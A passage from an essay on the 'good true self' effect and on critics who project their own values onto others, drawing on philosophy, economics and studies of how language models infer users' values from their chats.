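Two other findings suggest that something besides ordinary projection is involved. One is that the effect did not weaken for outsiders, in this case men with Arab names. Krueger and Clement describe earlier research in which people overprojected onto the general population and onto their own sex but not onto the other sex. If judgments of the true self worked the same way, the effect should have been weaker for outsiders. The comparison is imperfect, since sex and ethnicity are different divisions.

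The other finding comes from the original false consensus research. Ross and colleagues found that people inferred little about someone's distinguishing traits from a response that matched their own, and more from one that didn't. With the true self, the pattern is reversed, and observers seem to infer more from conduct they approve of. These results don't conflict if people are answering different questions. The aunt could think that Ruth's ambition sets her apart from other girls but has little to do with who Ruth really is. But the difference is hard to explain if the true self is just a person's most likely set of attitudes.

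### Whether there is a fact to be wrong about

All this leaves open whether a person has a true self for others to judge correctly. Strohminger and colleagues think not. They argue that the true self is not a scientific concept, because what people count as the true self depends on the observer's values and no evidence seems able to refute a claim about it. People will call even a miserable scoundrel good deep down. The researchers allow that the concept may be useful, but consider it "a fiction nonetheless". Christy, writing for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, adds that many researchers think the idea of traits waiting inside us to come out conflicts with what they know about personality, which develops over time as people respond to the demands of life.

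Their argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks. Observers who want different things often disagree about matters of fact, such as whether a tackle was a foul, and we don't conclude that there was no tackle. The argument from evidence is stronger, but it applies only to claims that nobody has made precise. It may be impossible to test whether Ruth is an architect deep down, but it is possible to test whether she would still put obedience first after a year away from home.

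The reply in Cognition and Culture tries to make a precise claim of this kind. Perhaps the mind contains a set of desires, some of them unconscious, that aim at a meaningful life, and "true self" refers to that set. People may believe many false things about it and still refer to it, just as the Vikings' word for lightning referred to something real even though they thought lightning was a bolt thrown by Thor. As evidence, the reply cites a nurse's record of dying patients, who regretted chasing money and fame and wished they had spent more time with friends and family.

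This would make the true self something we could study, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a nurse's recollections of conversations rather than a survey, and what matters to someone in her last weeks may differ from what mattered to her at thirty. Showing that people are happier when they feel true to themselves wouldn't help either. Rivera, Christy and colleagues (2019) argue that this connection doesn't require a real true self, because most people have learned to believe that they should live by their true selves and so take a feeling of authenticity as a sign that they are living well.

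If there is no true self, every claim about one is strictly false, including the friend's and the aunt's. The good-true-self effect would then not be a bias in the sense of a tendency to err in one direction. We could say at most that people are inconsistent, because they apply different rules to conduct they like and conduct they dislike, even when the evidence is the same.

### What philosophers mean by a deep self

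Some philosophers use a related idea that doesn't involve a hidden essence. Harry Frankfurt asked what makes an action fully a person's own. He described an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him. For Frankfurt, the addict identifies with the desire he wants to act on. Gary Watson appeals instead to a person's values, meaning what he judges worth doing, which may differ from what he most strongly desires.

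Both theories describe how the parts of someone's mind are related, and neither requires those parts to be good. A thief who wants to be moved by greed, and thinks greed worthwhile, has a greedy deep self. Ruth's deep self is obedient if she wants her sense of duty to guide her actions and judges that it should, whatever her friend thinks of obedience.

On Frankfurt's and Watson's views, the experiments reveal a bias in the ordinary sense. Readers who said that Jim, who has racist convictions, really valued equality were wrong about what he endorses, and we could measure their error by comparing their answers with his. A defender of the evaluative concept will reply that readers weren't trying to report what Jim endorses. That may well be true, but then they were talking about something other than what Frankfurt and Watson describe, and shouldn't treat their answers as information about Jim's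 commitments.

The experiments also create a difficulty for the philosophers, who often support these theories by appealing to what seems right about cases such as the unwilling addict. Most people disapprove of addiction, so they might side with the addict's wish to stop because they think it is the better wish, not because he endorses it. Cullen asks philosophers who tie responsibility to the true self to consider whether judgments formed this way are fit to support their theories. A willing addict, or a man who fights his own impulse to be kind, would be a fairer test.

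Susan Wolf gives goodness a larger role, but in a theory of responsibility and not in the definition of the self. In her view, a responsible person must be able to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does wrong therefore deserves blame only if he could have done otherwise. Credit for doing the right thing for the right reasons doesn't have that condition. For example, a mother who loves her children so much that she can't help running into a burning house to save them deserves no less credit than a calm mother who could have stayed outside.

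If Wolf is right, people who excuse an irresistible bad impulse but still praise an irresistible good one may be applying a sound principle about responsibility rather than showing bias. Cullen doubts that this explains his own results, because readers also blamed the slave owner less when they learned about his adoption, even though the slave owner could presumably have acted differently. Wolf could reply that a man brought up among slave owners may have been less able to see that slavery was wrong. Either way, Wolf's theory is about when to blame someone, so it gives Ruth's friend no reason to think that Ruth already agrees with her.

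### How to tell the explanations apart

Existing studies rarely separate these accounts because they ask only one kind of question. A better experiment could ask liberal and conservative readers for both a probability and a true-self rating. Readers would learn that 100 people very like the character went through long interviews about their lives, and that 40 of them concluded that the new belief was really their own. Readers would then estimate the chance that this character would conclude the same, and separately rate how far the change came from his true self.

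If people are making reasonable inferences, liberals and conservatives should both give probabilities close to 40%, and their true-self ratings should converge. If the probabilities converge but the ratings still differ, this would favour the view that the concept includes a value judgment, since readers would agree about the psychology but still disagree about the self. If the probabilities also differ widely, people are projecting more than the evidence allows, whether from habit or because they want to.

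To test whether people see goodness in others because they want to, researchers could give them a reason to think badly of someone. For instance, participants might learn that they will keep a bonus if they judge that a reformed character doesn't deserve it. If their belief in his goodness is motivated, it should weaken. The study should measure both how deserving they think he is and how they rate his true self, because money could affect one without the other.

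Researchers could test the essentialist explanation by repeating the last three studies by Christy and his colleagues, but asking participants about good and bad changes instead of whether true selves exist. If essentialist thinking makes people see true selves as good, encouraging it in some unrelated area should increase the gap between their ratings of good and bad changes. If it raises both ratings equally, essentialism explains why Ruth's friend and her aunt both look for something deep in Ruth, but we'd need another explanation for what each of them finds there.

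## How projection turns an internal criticism into an external one

Whatever leads Ruth's friend to see her own values in Ruth, she uses her opinion of who Ruth is to argue that Ruth is wrong. That argument needs a premise that the friend can unknowingly take from her own values.

### The argument step by step

Let J be the judgment under criticism and C the value the critic appeals to. In the friend's argument, J is Ruth's judgment that it would be wrong to study architecture against her parents' wishes, and C is what she told her cousin, that nobody should give up a talent to keep the peace at home.

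1. Ruth judges J.
2. Ruth is more deeply committed to C than to J.
3. C conflicts with J.
4. So J is mistaken by Ruth's own standards.

The friend has good evidence that Ruth judges J, because Ruth has said so and meant it. The friend can find out whether C conflicts with J mostly by working out what each implies. Ruth might object that more than peace is at stake in her family, but she and her friend can discuss that by looking at the facts.

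The claim about depth is harder to support because it combines two claims, that Ruth accepts C and that C has more authority for her than J. Her talk with her cousin is evidence that she accepts C. It is very weak evidence that C has more authority, since people sincerely assert many things without having considered what they would give up for them. J also rests on a general principle, that children should put their parents first, so the friend can't argue that C outranks J because general principles usually outrank judgments about single cases. The friend has to show that one of Ruth's principles outranks another.

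The friend herself thinks that using a talent matters more than obeying one's parents. When the evidence doesn't settle which of the two is deeper in Ruth, she projects her own ranking onto Ruth. The argument she can support is then different: Ruth judges J, C matters more than obedience, C conflicts with J, so J is mistaken. That argument may be sound, but it is an external criticism because it relies on a ranking that Ruth need not share.

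Projection can make a criticism external even when every value in the argument is Ruth's. She accepts C, and only the ranking comes from her friend. A critic therefore can't prove that a criticism is internal just by quoting the person accurately.

### Two critics with the same facts

Suppose Ruth has also secretly applied to architecture school, and her friend and her aunt have both found out. They now know the same four things about her, and each can fit all four into her own account.

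| What both know | The friend's reading | The aunt's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says that her parents come first | She is repeating what they taught her | She has thought about it and means it |
| She told her cousin not to give up a talent | She could be honest because her own future wasn't at stake | She was comforting an unhappy girl |
| She applied in secret | She couldn't bear to let the career go | She hid it because she knew it was wrong |
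| She resents her brother for leaving to study | She believes that she deserves the same chance | She is envious, and will get over it |

The friend concludes that Ruth is wrong, by her own standards, to stay at home. The aunt's argument has the same form with the two values exchanged:

1. Ruth judges that nobody should give up a talent to keep the peace at home.
2. Ruth is more deeply committed to putting her parents first.
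3. Putting her parents first conflicts with that judgment.
4. So the judgment is mistaken by Ruth's own standards, and she should withdraw the application.

Neither the friend nor the aunt has invented anything, but the last three facts in the table are about as likely on one ranking as on the other. A woman who put the career first but feared her parents might apply in secret, and so might a woman who put her parents first but gave in to temptation. Facts that are equally likely on both rankings should not change the odds between them, however many a critic collects. If the friend began at two to one for independence and the aunt at two to one for duty, both should stay there. But each can now list facts that fit her view, and may well feel surer than before.

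Ruth's statement that her parents come first is different because it ranks her values, and that ranking supports the aunt's view. The aunt may still be projecting. She is projecting if she would have dismissed Ruth's words as youthful selfishness if Ruth had put the career first. Liberals and conservatives each tend to find their own side's values in a stranger's true self, so there is some reason to suspect both women of projecting.

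A critic can check herself by stating how she reads people as a general rule, then applying it to a case where she dislikes the result. If the friend thinks that secret conduct reveals what someone most values, she should also think so when a man who praises honesty secretly cheats on his taxes. If she would call his cheating a weakness, she needs to explain why Ruth's application isn't one too.

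### Showing a conflict without claiming depth

The friend could drop the claim about depth and still have something to tell Ruth. If Ruth says she holds two beliefs that conflict, anyone can point this out, whatever their own values. The conflict means that Ruth must change something, but it need not be J. She could give up either belief or narrow one of them, for instance by allowing that a talent should give way to a parent's serious wishes but not to a wish for a quiet house.

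A puzzle about gambling shows the difference precisely. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a version that the statistician Leonard Savage tried on himself. He chose first between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4.

| Gamble | Chance of nothing | Chance of 500,000 dollars | Chance of 2.5 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
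| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Savage did at first. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, rules out this combination. The theory weights the value of each outcome by its probability. If winning nothing has a value of 0, the smaller prize 1 and the larger prize *v*, then Gamble 1 is better than Gamble 2 only if 1 > 0.89 + 0.1*v*, which means *v* < 1.1. Gamble 4 is better than Gamble 3 only if 0.1*v* > 0.11, which means *v* > 1.1. No value of *v* satisfies both conditions.

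Savage accepted the theory, so he had to change one of his preferences. The theory allows someone to prefer Gambles 1 and 3, or Gambles 2 and 4, but gives no reason to choose one pair over the other. To decide, he imagined a further choice between 500,000 dollars for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of 2.5 million. He preferred the certain money, so he kept Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that the further choice only added another preference to a set that already conflicted. Savage let it decide because he felt more confident about it, but someone else might have trusted their attraction to Gamble 4 instead.

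A colleague could have proved to Savage that his preferences conflicted, but the proof would not have supported the further claim that Savage had really preferred Gamble 3 all along. Savage resolved the conflict by his own reflection, and Ruth can do the same once somebody points out hers. That makes the weaker criticism worth offering. It is fully internal and may start her thinking, though it doesn't establish that she should go to architecture school.

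### The economists' inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues wrote mainly about economists who do claim to know people's underlying preferences. Experiments have often found that choices depend on details that seem irrelevant. In one, students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. It seems irrational for the framing to make so much difference, but we can't tell from that whether the first price is too high or the second too low.

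This is awkward for economists who judge policies by whether people get what they prefer. Many respond with preference purification. They work out what someone would have chosen with full attention and information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control, and treat that as the person's real preference. According to Infante and colleagues, this amounts to picturing a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they reach the outside world. The picture resembles a true self beneath a surface self, except that the hidden part is rational instead of morally good.

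To test it, they imagine a man called Joe who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria according to which is more prominent on the counter. They then give him a perfect memory, enormous intelligence, complete self-control and all the published facts about food. Joe would now make the same choice wherever the cake stood if reasoning could establish exactly how much pleasure is worth how much health, but nobody has shown that it can. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever dish is more prominent. He could adopt a fixed preference for the sake of consistency, but it would be new and perhaps arbitrary, so it wouldn't reveal what he had preferred before.

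The cafeteria's director still has to put something at the front. If she puts the fruit there because she thinks it healthier, and then says that her customers really prefer it, she has substituted her own view of health for the preference Joe lacks. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made such interventions famous as "nudges", say that they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante and colleagues think that this kind of language makes paternalism easier to accept, because the planner no longer looks like the guardian of someone incompetent. They contrast this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate for the child's own good and doesn't need to pretend that wanting it was a mistake.

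They do accept that some choices are mistakes by the chooser's own standards. When energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to find the cheapest, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Price ranks the tariffs objectively, but there is no comparable way to rank cake against fruit, or a career against a duty to one's parents.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that purification doesn't need an inner rational agent if we understand it in terms of structural rationality, which is roughly whether someone's attitudes fit together. This may well answer the charge that economists have imagined a second reasoner inside each of us. But Savage could have made his attitudes fit together in either of two ways, so a critic who appeals to coherence needs another reason for saying which attitude should change.

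### Berlin on the "real" self

Nudges are fairly gentle, since someone who wants the cake can still take it. Isaiah Berlin was concerned with what governments do when they claim to know people's real wishes. His *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) separates negative liberty, the area in which others leave a person alone to act, from positive liberty, being one's own master. The ideal of self-mastery suggests that each person has a part that should rule and a part that should obey, which makes it easy to call the ruling part the "real" self.

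According to Berlin, a coercer may start by claiming that people would pursue some goal, such as justice or public health, if they understood more, and that it is sometimes right to force them toward it. At most, this implies that they wouldn't resist if they were as wise as the coercer and saw their interests the same way. The coercer may then make the far stronger claim that a hidden self within them is already pursuing the goal, even though everything they say and do contradicts this. A ruler who believes this can ignore what people actually want, and even torture them, on behalf of their real selves. Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

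The stronger claim, that citizens have "really" chosen a policy, appeals to rulers because it means they are not overriding anyone and have nothing to justify. A government that claims only to know better than its citizens admits that it is overriding them, so it owes them a justification. Berlin objects in the same way to people who give up some liberty for the sake of equality and then say that liberty has grown. He thinks such a sacrifice can be right, but he wants them to admit that they have lost some liberty.

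Ruth's friend only talks to her, so the worst of this danger is absent. But she makes the same move from what Ruth would think if she saw things as the friend does to what Ruth thinks already. Wanting Ruth to be free doesn't exempt her. Berlin grants that people can misuse negative liberty in this way too, when the person they protect from interference is an imagined "real" one whose goals the actual person has never dreamed of. The friend would be doing this if she kept away relatives whose company Ruth wanted and called it defending Ruth's independence. Berlin thinks positive liberty lends itself more easily to such abuse, but his claim is about history, not logic.

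### How far a critic can idealise someone

A critic can't treat everything Ruth now believes as final, because people make mistakes about what their own values require. Bernard Williams's essay *Internal and external reasons* offers a way to decide how much a critic may correct before the standard stops being Ruth's.

For Williams, someone has an internal reason to act only if doing so would serve something in her "subjective motivational set", which includes her desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotion and ways of evaluating things. An external reason would apply to her whatever the set contained. Williams suspects that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or misleading ways of saying something else.

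He allows critics to correct factual errors. If a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the petrol in front of him is gin, he has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he has. Suppose Ruth falsely believes that her parents would lose their house without her wages. A friend who corrects her changes her view of what to do while relying entirely on Ruth's own concern for her parents.

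Deliberation can change more than beliefs about facts. Ruth might combine her aims by putting off her studies for two years, or imagine life as an architect so concretely that she wants it either more or less. Williams says that if her aims can't be reconciled, she can consider which one she gives the most weight. So his account allows for the ranking that internal criticism needs, but Ruth produces it by deliberating. The friend can encourage her to deliberate and can predict the result, but the prediction may be wrong.

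Even a successful appeal to an internal reason may prove less than the friend wants. Williams points out that someone can have a reason to do something and stronger reasons not to. Ruth's longing gives her a reason to study architecture, and she would probably say so herself, but she thinks her duty to her parents outweighs it.

Imagination makes the outcome of Ruth's deliberation less definite. The friend might take her to spend a day in an architect's studio, and the aunt might ask her to picture her mother eating alone. Both would give Ruth a fuller sense of what a choice involves, and her conclusion could depend on which came first. Williams accepts this indeterminacy. He thinks rational thought shades into inspiration and conversion with no fixed boundary, so it will sometimes be vague whether a person has a reason. This vagueness is a more serious problem for someone who claims that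 J is mistaken by Ruth's own standards. If equally good deliberation could take Ruth from her present values to either verdict, there is no single idealised Ruth whose verdict overrules the one she has given.

Other philosophers would let the critic idealise much further. According to Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant thought that knowing by pure reason that an act is right is enough to give someone a reason to do it. A follower of Kant might therefore say that the moral law is every rational person's own standard, and that a critic who applies it to Ruth is criticising her from inside. But then every correct moral criticism of a rational person is internal. Telling Ruth that she is wrong by her own standards would convey nothing about her in particular, although she would naturally hear it as a remark about her.

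Williams's position may have a related weakness. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* raises the possibility that it fails on its own terms because it depends on the idea of a rationally sound route of deliberation. This could happen, for example, if the test of soundness came from outside Ruth's motivations, because the position would then rely on an external standard.

In practice, each correction should be one that Ruth could recognise as a correction given what she now believes and values. The news that her parents' house is safe passes this test, but the suggestion that a more mature Ruth would care less about obedience fails it, because the friend has built the disputed ranking into her own idea of maturity.

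### When the critic's values match the person's

The friend might be right. Perhaps Ruth does put her talent above obedience and has never admitted it, in which case J is mistaken by her own standards. But because the friend reached her conclusion by projecting, she didn't have good grounds for it, and she would have felt just as sure if Ruth's values had been different.

How far this excuses her depends on how widely people share the value. Williams considers someone who needs medicine but persistently and convincingly denies caring about his health. We may still tell him he has a reason to take it, because we think he must want to be well at some level. Williams calls such claims "optimistic". The optimism is usually justified for health, since almost everyone wants to be well, but people differ much more over careers and parents. The friend also corrects only people who seem to disagree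 with her, and they are less likely than others to share her ranking deep down.

Shared history can give her better grounds. If she and Ruth have faced similar choices for twenty years and usually weighed them the same way, she has evidence about Ruth in particular and may be projecting very little. She should then be able to describe some of those choices, and Ruth could say whether they are like this one.

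### Priorities the person has stated

A critic sometimes doesn't have to guess which of a person's attitudes is the real one, because the person has already ranked them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes someone who fails to control a passion that "you yourself would rather be rid of" and so misses what he recognises as his true interests. A critic could remind him of this whatever she thought of the passion herself.

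If Ruth had said she obeyed mainly out of fear and wished she could stop, her friend would have a strong internal criticism. But the only ranking Ruth has given puts her parents first. A critic who relies on stated priorities must therefore start closer to the aunt's position, and the friend can't appeal to Ruth's priorities only when they suit her.

Stated priorities don't end the discussion, because people usually state them in general terms. When Ruth says that her parents come first, she may be thinking of holidays and money, and may never have asked herself whether that priority covers her whole working life. She may also have been speaking to someone she wanted to please. The friend can ask her about both without offering a theory of who Ruth is. The best evidence would be a priority that Ruth stated before the argument began, about a choice like this one, to someone with no stake in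 her answer.

### When the external criticism is correct

Nothing so far shows that Ruth is right to stay at home, since an external criticism of her choice can still be true. Perhaps every adult has a right to choose her own work, and a daughter who thinks otherwise is mistaken about morality, whatever she values most deeply.

Williams doubts that there are external reasons, but he still thinks it can be perfectly sensible to criticize someone openly, by telling him that he is cruel, selfish, inconsiderate or imprudent, or that things would be a lot nicer if he cared about what he now ignores. He objects to the further suggestion that the person is being irrational, and calls it "bluff" once the critic has given up any claim that the person's own motivations support her criticism.

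His example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. They would still insist if they learned that nothing in Owen could lead him to enlist. They openly hold him to a standard of family honour that he doesn't share, so he can ask why his ancestors' careers should bind him. If they told him instead that he was a soldier at heart, they would want the same thing from him, but he would have to defend his knowledge of himself before he could challenge that standard.

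So when the friend's external criticism is correct, her mistake is to present it as Ruth's own. She should say that adults have a right to choose their work and then argue for that claim.

### What the disguise costs

Most critics who project believe what they say. Strohminger and colleagues report that people tend to see an improvement in someone as the discovery of something that was there all along, and hardly as a change. So the friend's own preference may feel to her like an observation about Ruth. She misleads Ruth unintentionally, and her fault is that she made a claim about Ruth's mind without checking it.

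It is worse if the friend knows that the ranking is her own and attributes it to Ruth because that will persuade Ruth more easily. Berlin writes that deceiving people, even for their own benefit, treats their ends as "less ultimate and sacred than my own". The friend would be deceiving Ruth about what those ends are. Ruth has a special authority to say what she values, and her friend would be using that authority to support her own opinion about how daughters should live.

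The disguise also makes it harder for Ruth to object. She can ordinarily challenge an external critic's standard or an internal critic's evidence, but a disguised criticism weakens both replies. When Ruth questions the standard, her friend can answer that it is Ruth's own. When Ruth denies that, her friend can put the denial down to her upbringing. At that point, nothing Ruth says can count against the claim. (Her eventual agreement might seem to count in its favour, but people can agree for many reasons.)

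The conversation also shifts to what Ruth is really like, and her friend acts as the expert. They could have discussed what children owe their parents instead, and either could have learned something from the other. If Ruth goes to architecture school and regrets it, her friend can avoid responsibility for the advice by saying she was only helping Ruth do what Ruth wanted.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more candid practice for economists. For example, a doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risk were inconsistent. The doctor can adjust, or "regularise", the answers to fit a usable model without claiming that the patient had the adjusted preferences all along. The doctor takes responsibility for the adjustment, and others can question it.

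Ruth is awake, so her friend doesn't need to fill the gaps for her. The friend can point out that what Ruth told her cousin doesn't fit with what Ruth says about her own case. The friend can add that she herself would keep the advice and give up the obedience, and explain why. Ruth can then reject that ranking without proving anything about who she is deep down.

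## Whether AI systems read their own values into users

Ruth might take her question to an AI system instead of a friend. If it told her that deep down she wants to build things, it would be inferring this only from what she typed, including the choices she described, and it could go wrong in the same way as her friend. Checking that its answer fits what Ruth has done isn't enough to show whether it has gone wrong, because other answers will fit too.

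### Why conduct fits more than one set of values

Suppose a man smokes every day and says he wants to quit. Most people would say he values his health but has trouble resisting cigarettes. He might instead like smoking, have no intention of giving it up, and talk about quitting to stop his family from nagging him. Both explanations fit everything he says and does.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They divide any explanation of a person's behavior into two parts. The reward function, *R*, gives how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns those values into behavior, and includes all the person's foresight, bias and weakness of will. The explanation fits when *p*(*R*) = *π*, where *π* is the person's behavior.

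An observer sees only a person's conduct and has to infer the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any conduct and any reward function, some planner produces that conduct from that reward function. The proof is very short, because we can choose a planner that produces the conduct whatever the person values. The table gives five explanations of the smoker's conduct, and the last three follow constructions from their paper.

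| What he values | How his values lead to what he does |
|---|---|
| Health more than smoking | He means what he says, but gives in when a craving comes |
| Smoking, and peace at home | He gets both, by smoking and promising to quit |
| Doing and saying exactly what he does | He always does what he values most at that moment |
| Nothing at all | He would do the same things whatever he valued |
| The exact opposite of the first row | He mistakes each value for its opposite, then acts like the man in the first row |

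The last three are absurd, but nothing he does is evidence against them. Watching him for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what he would do in every possible situation.

Even for the two sensible accounts, more observation would not tell us which is right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he buys a packet whenever his enjoyment of it plus the pull of the craving, both measured in dollars, comes to more than the price. If we raise the price and he stops buying at 12 dollars, we know that enjoyment and craving add up to 12, but the enjoyment could be worth all 12 dollars or only 3. At a price of 10 dollars, he gains 2 dollars from every packet in the first case and loses 7 in the second. A tax that made him stop would therefore hurt him in the first case and help him in the second, though his purchases would look the same in both.

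The smoker says he wants to quit, and perhaps he hands his cigarettes to his wife every Sunday evening. This supports the view that he values his health, but only if we assume that people usually mean such statements, or that calm choices reveal more about someone's values than choices made during a craving. Those assumptions are reasonable, but we didn't get them from observing him.

The usual advice when several explanations fit is to take the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. By this measure the absurd explanations do very well. To say that he values doing exactly what he does, a program needs a description of his conduct and hardly anything else. The exact opposite of a sensible explanation is also about as short as the sensible one, since the program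 only has to reverse two signs. (Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that favoured the right answer. The result applies to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.)

They argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it must specify how strong each of a person's biases is in each situation, but they call this a conjecture. Proving it would require an exact definition of "sensible", and having one would already solve most of the problem.

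A system that infers values must therefore start with some assumptions about which values and weaknesses people are likely to have. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be sufficient, given enough data. We judge one another's desires and weaknesses every day and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that we share many of these assumptions. For example, almost everyone assumes that a smoker cares about his health.

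Ruth's friend and her aunt disagree about the assumption that matters in her case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite similar disagreements, including research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in gambles like those that troubled Savage. They conclude that an explanation of someone's conduct also tells us about the culture and personality of the person giving it. The experiments on true selves reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

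### Where a language model's assumptions could come from

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict how a text will continue by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Its developers then train it further, for instance to be helpful and avoid causing harm. At either stage, the model could pick up assumptions about what people value deep down.

If people write about true selves in the way they judge them, a model that has learned from their writing might tell a reformed drinker that he has found his real self simply because people say this, without adding any values of its own. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models whose inner workings are open to researchers. They found that the distinctions between concerns such as care, loyalty and authority emerge in the first stage of training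 and that later training changes them selectively. This offers some support for the idea that models absorb moral concepts from text, but the study didn't cover beliefs about true selves, so it remains a guess that models learn the good-true-self effect in the same way.

Further training may also lead a model to favour some values over others. A model's values here are only the considerations it regularly ranks above others in its answers, whether or not it cares about anything.

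A developer's instructions are another possible source. A developer has good reason to tell an assistant to serve the goal behind a request. Someone who asks for help wording a job application, for example, obviously wants the job. But in Ruth's case, the same instruction would require the model to decide what she ultimately wants, without giving it a method for doing so.

Yun, Su and Wang (2026) give an example of such an instruction in *AI and My Values*. They built a chatbot for an experiment and had a second model plan its conversations. One version of the instructions told the second model to act as an "expert conversation psychologist", to identify the user's "core motivations, fears, values", and to produce five to seven profound psychological insights. A model told to produce at least five insights will do so even if the conversations support only two.

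Deference to users would have the opposite effect. A model that gave great weight to what users say about themselves would accept Ruth's statement that her parents come first, whichever value its training favoured. Developers might want such deference out of respect for users. It could also arise by accident, if training rewards answers that users like. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models adapted their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity.

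A deferential model could still misjudge what Ruth values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. If Ruth had just been complaining about her parents, the model might agree that she has always wanted to leave. We can't tell from a description of a model's training whether it would defer to users or rely on its own values, so we have to look at what models do.

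### Inferring values from a month of chat

Yun and colleagues recruited 20 people in their twenties, with an average age of about 23, through their own networks. They had 15 cultural identities between them, and included medical students, historians and engineers. Each chatted for several weeks with a bot called Day, which had instructions to behave like a good friend and never to identify itself as an AI. The instructions that shaped its personality didn't mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages to Day over eight or nine sessions, on topics such as their jobs, their friends and what they were cooking.

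Participants also filled in a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who divides human values into 19 kinds. It has three statements for each value, such as "It is important to her to make her own decisions about her life", and people rate from 1 to 6 how much the person described is like them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read each participant's conversations and answered all 57 items as if it were that participant. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, had written Day's side of the conversations.

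Gemini gave exactly the participant's own answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The correlation between inferred and self-reported values was about .58. These figures are less impressive than they look. If people's answers were spread evenly over the six points, random guesses would match 17% of them and come within one point of 44%. A correlation can also be fairly high without much knowledge of individuals, because most young adults value their independence more than obeying every rule. To measure how much Gemini learned about each person, we would need to compare its accuracy with that of guessing the average participant's answers for everyone.

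The last column of the table shows weighted kappa for each value, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | .48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | .41 |
| Caring for people close to one | 47.6% | 76.2% | .33 |
| Self-direction in action | 42.9% | 73.0% | .32 |
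| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | .15 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | .11 |
| A secure and stable society | 20.6% | 54.0% | .08 |
| Avoiding shame and humiliation | 19.0% | 50.8% | .07 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | .01 |

(All the published percentages are multiples of 1/63, which would fit 21 people answering three questions each. The study had 20 participants, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

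In the last row, Gemini came within one point of participants' answers about independent thought three quarters of the time, but its agreement with them was no better than chance. This can happen when nearly everybody gives a similar answer. A system that rated everyone as valuing independent thought highly would usually be nearly right about people like these, but its ratings wouldn't show which of them value it more, and they would be badly off for someone who doesn't value it.

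Yun and colleagues report that the inferred answers overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. In discussing the study's limits, they add that their models also tended to underestimate power. They don't say by how much, and their table by value gives the size of the disagreements but not their direction. The questionnaire measures tradition partly by whether someone thinks it important to follow her family's customs. If this pattern is right, a system with this bias would tend to recognize what Ruth values as an architect but miss what she values as a daughter.

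Gemini also wrote a short explanation for each answer, in the first person and in the participant's style. One participant, P6, had rated the importance of his country being secure and stable 5 out of 6. Gemini, answering for him, rated it 2. The subject had never come up in his chats, and Gemini wrote that it was "not really something I think about." After reading this, P6 began to doubt his own answer. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it."

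But the questionnaire asks how important something is, and people can value a thing highly, such as clean drinking water, without often thinking about it. Yun and colleagues treat P6's reaction as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. P6 may have been especially receptive. He also thought that his wish to be rich had shown in his chats without his admitting it, and that the system sometimes captured his real position better than he had. Yet before reading any explanations, he had compared two unlabelled charts of his values and chosen the one based on his own answers, as had 14 of the other 19 participants.

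The method can also work, as it did for another participant, P3. He had given the same statement a 5, and Gemini also gave him a 5, although he had never discussed national security with Day. Gemini drew on his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. P3 was impressed that it hadn't given him a 6, because he had also talked about the horrors of war and was not a "mindless" patriot.

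### How models judge right and wrong

To say that a system projects its values, we also need to know what it values. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenes that researchers had shown to a representative sample of Americans in a 2015 study. In each scene, someone breaks one kind of moral rule or, in some cases, only a social convention. In one, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew, which violates authority. In another, a man tells his fiancée that she has to switch to his political party, which violates liberty. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

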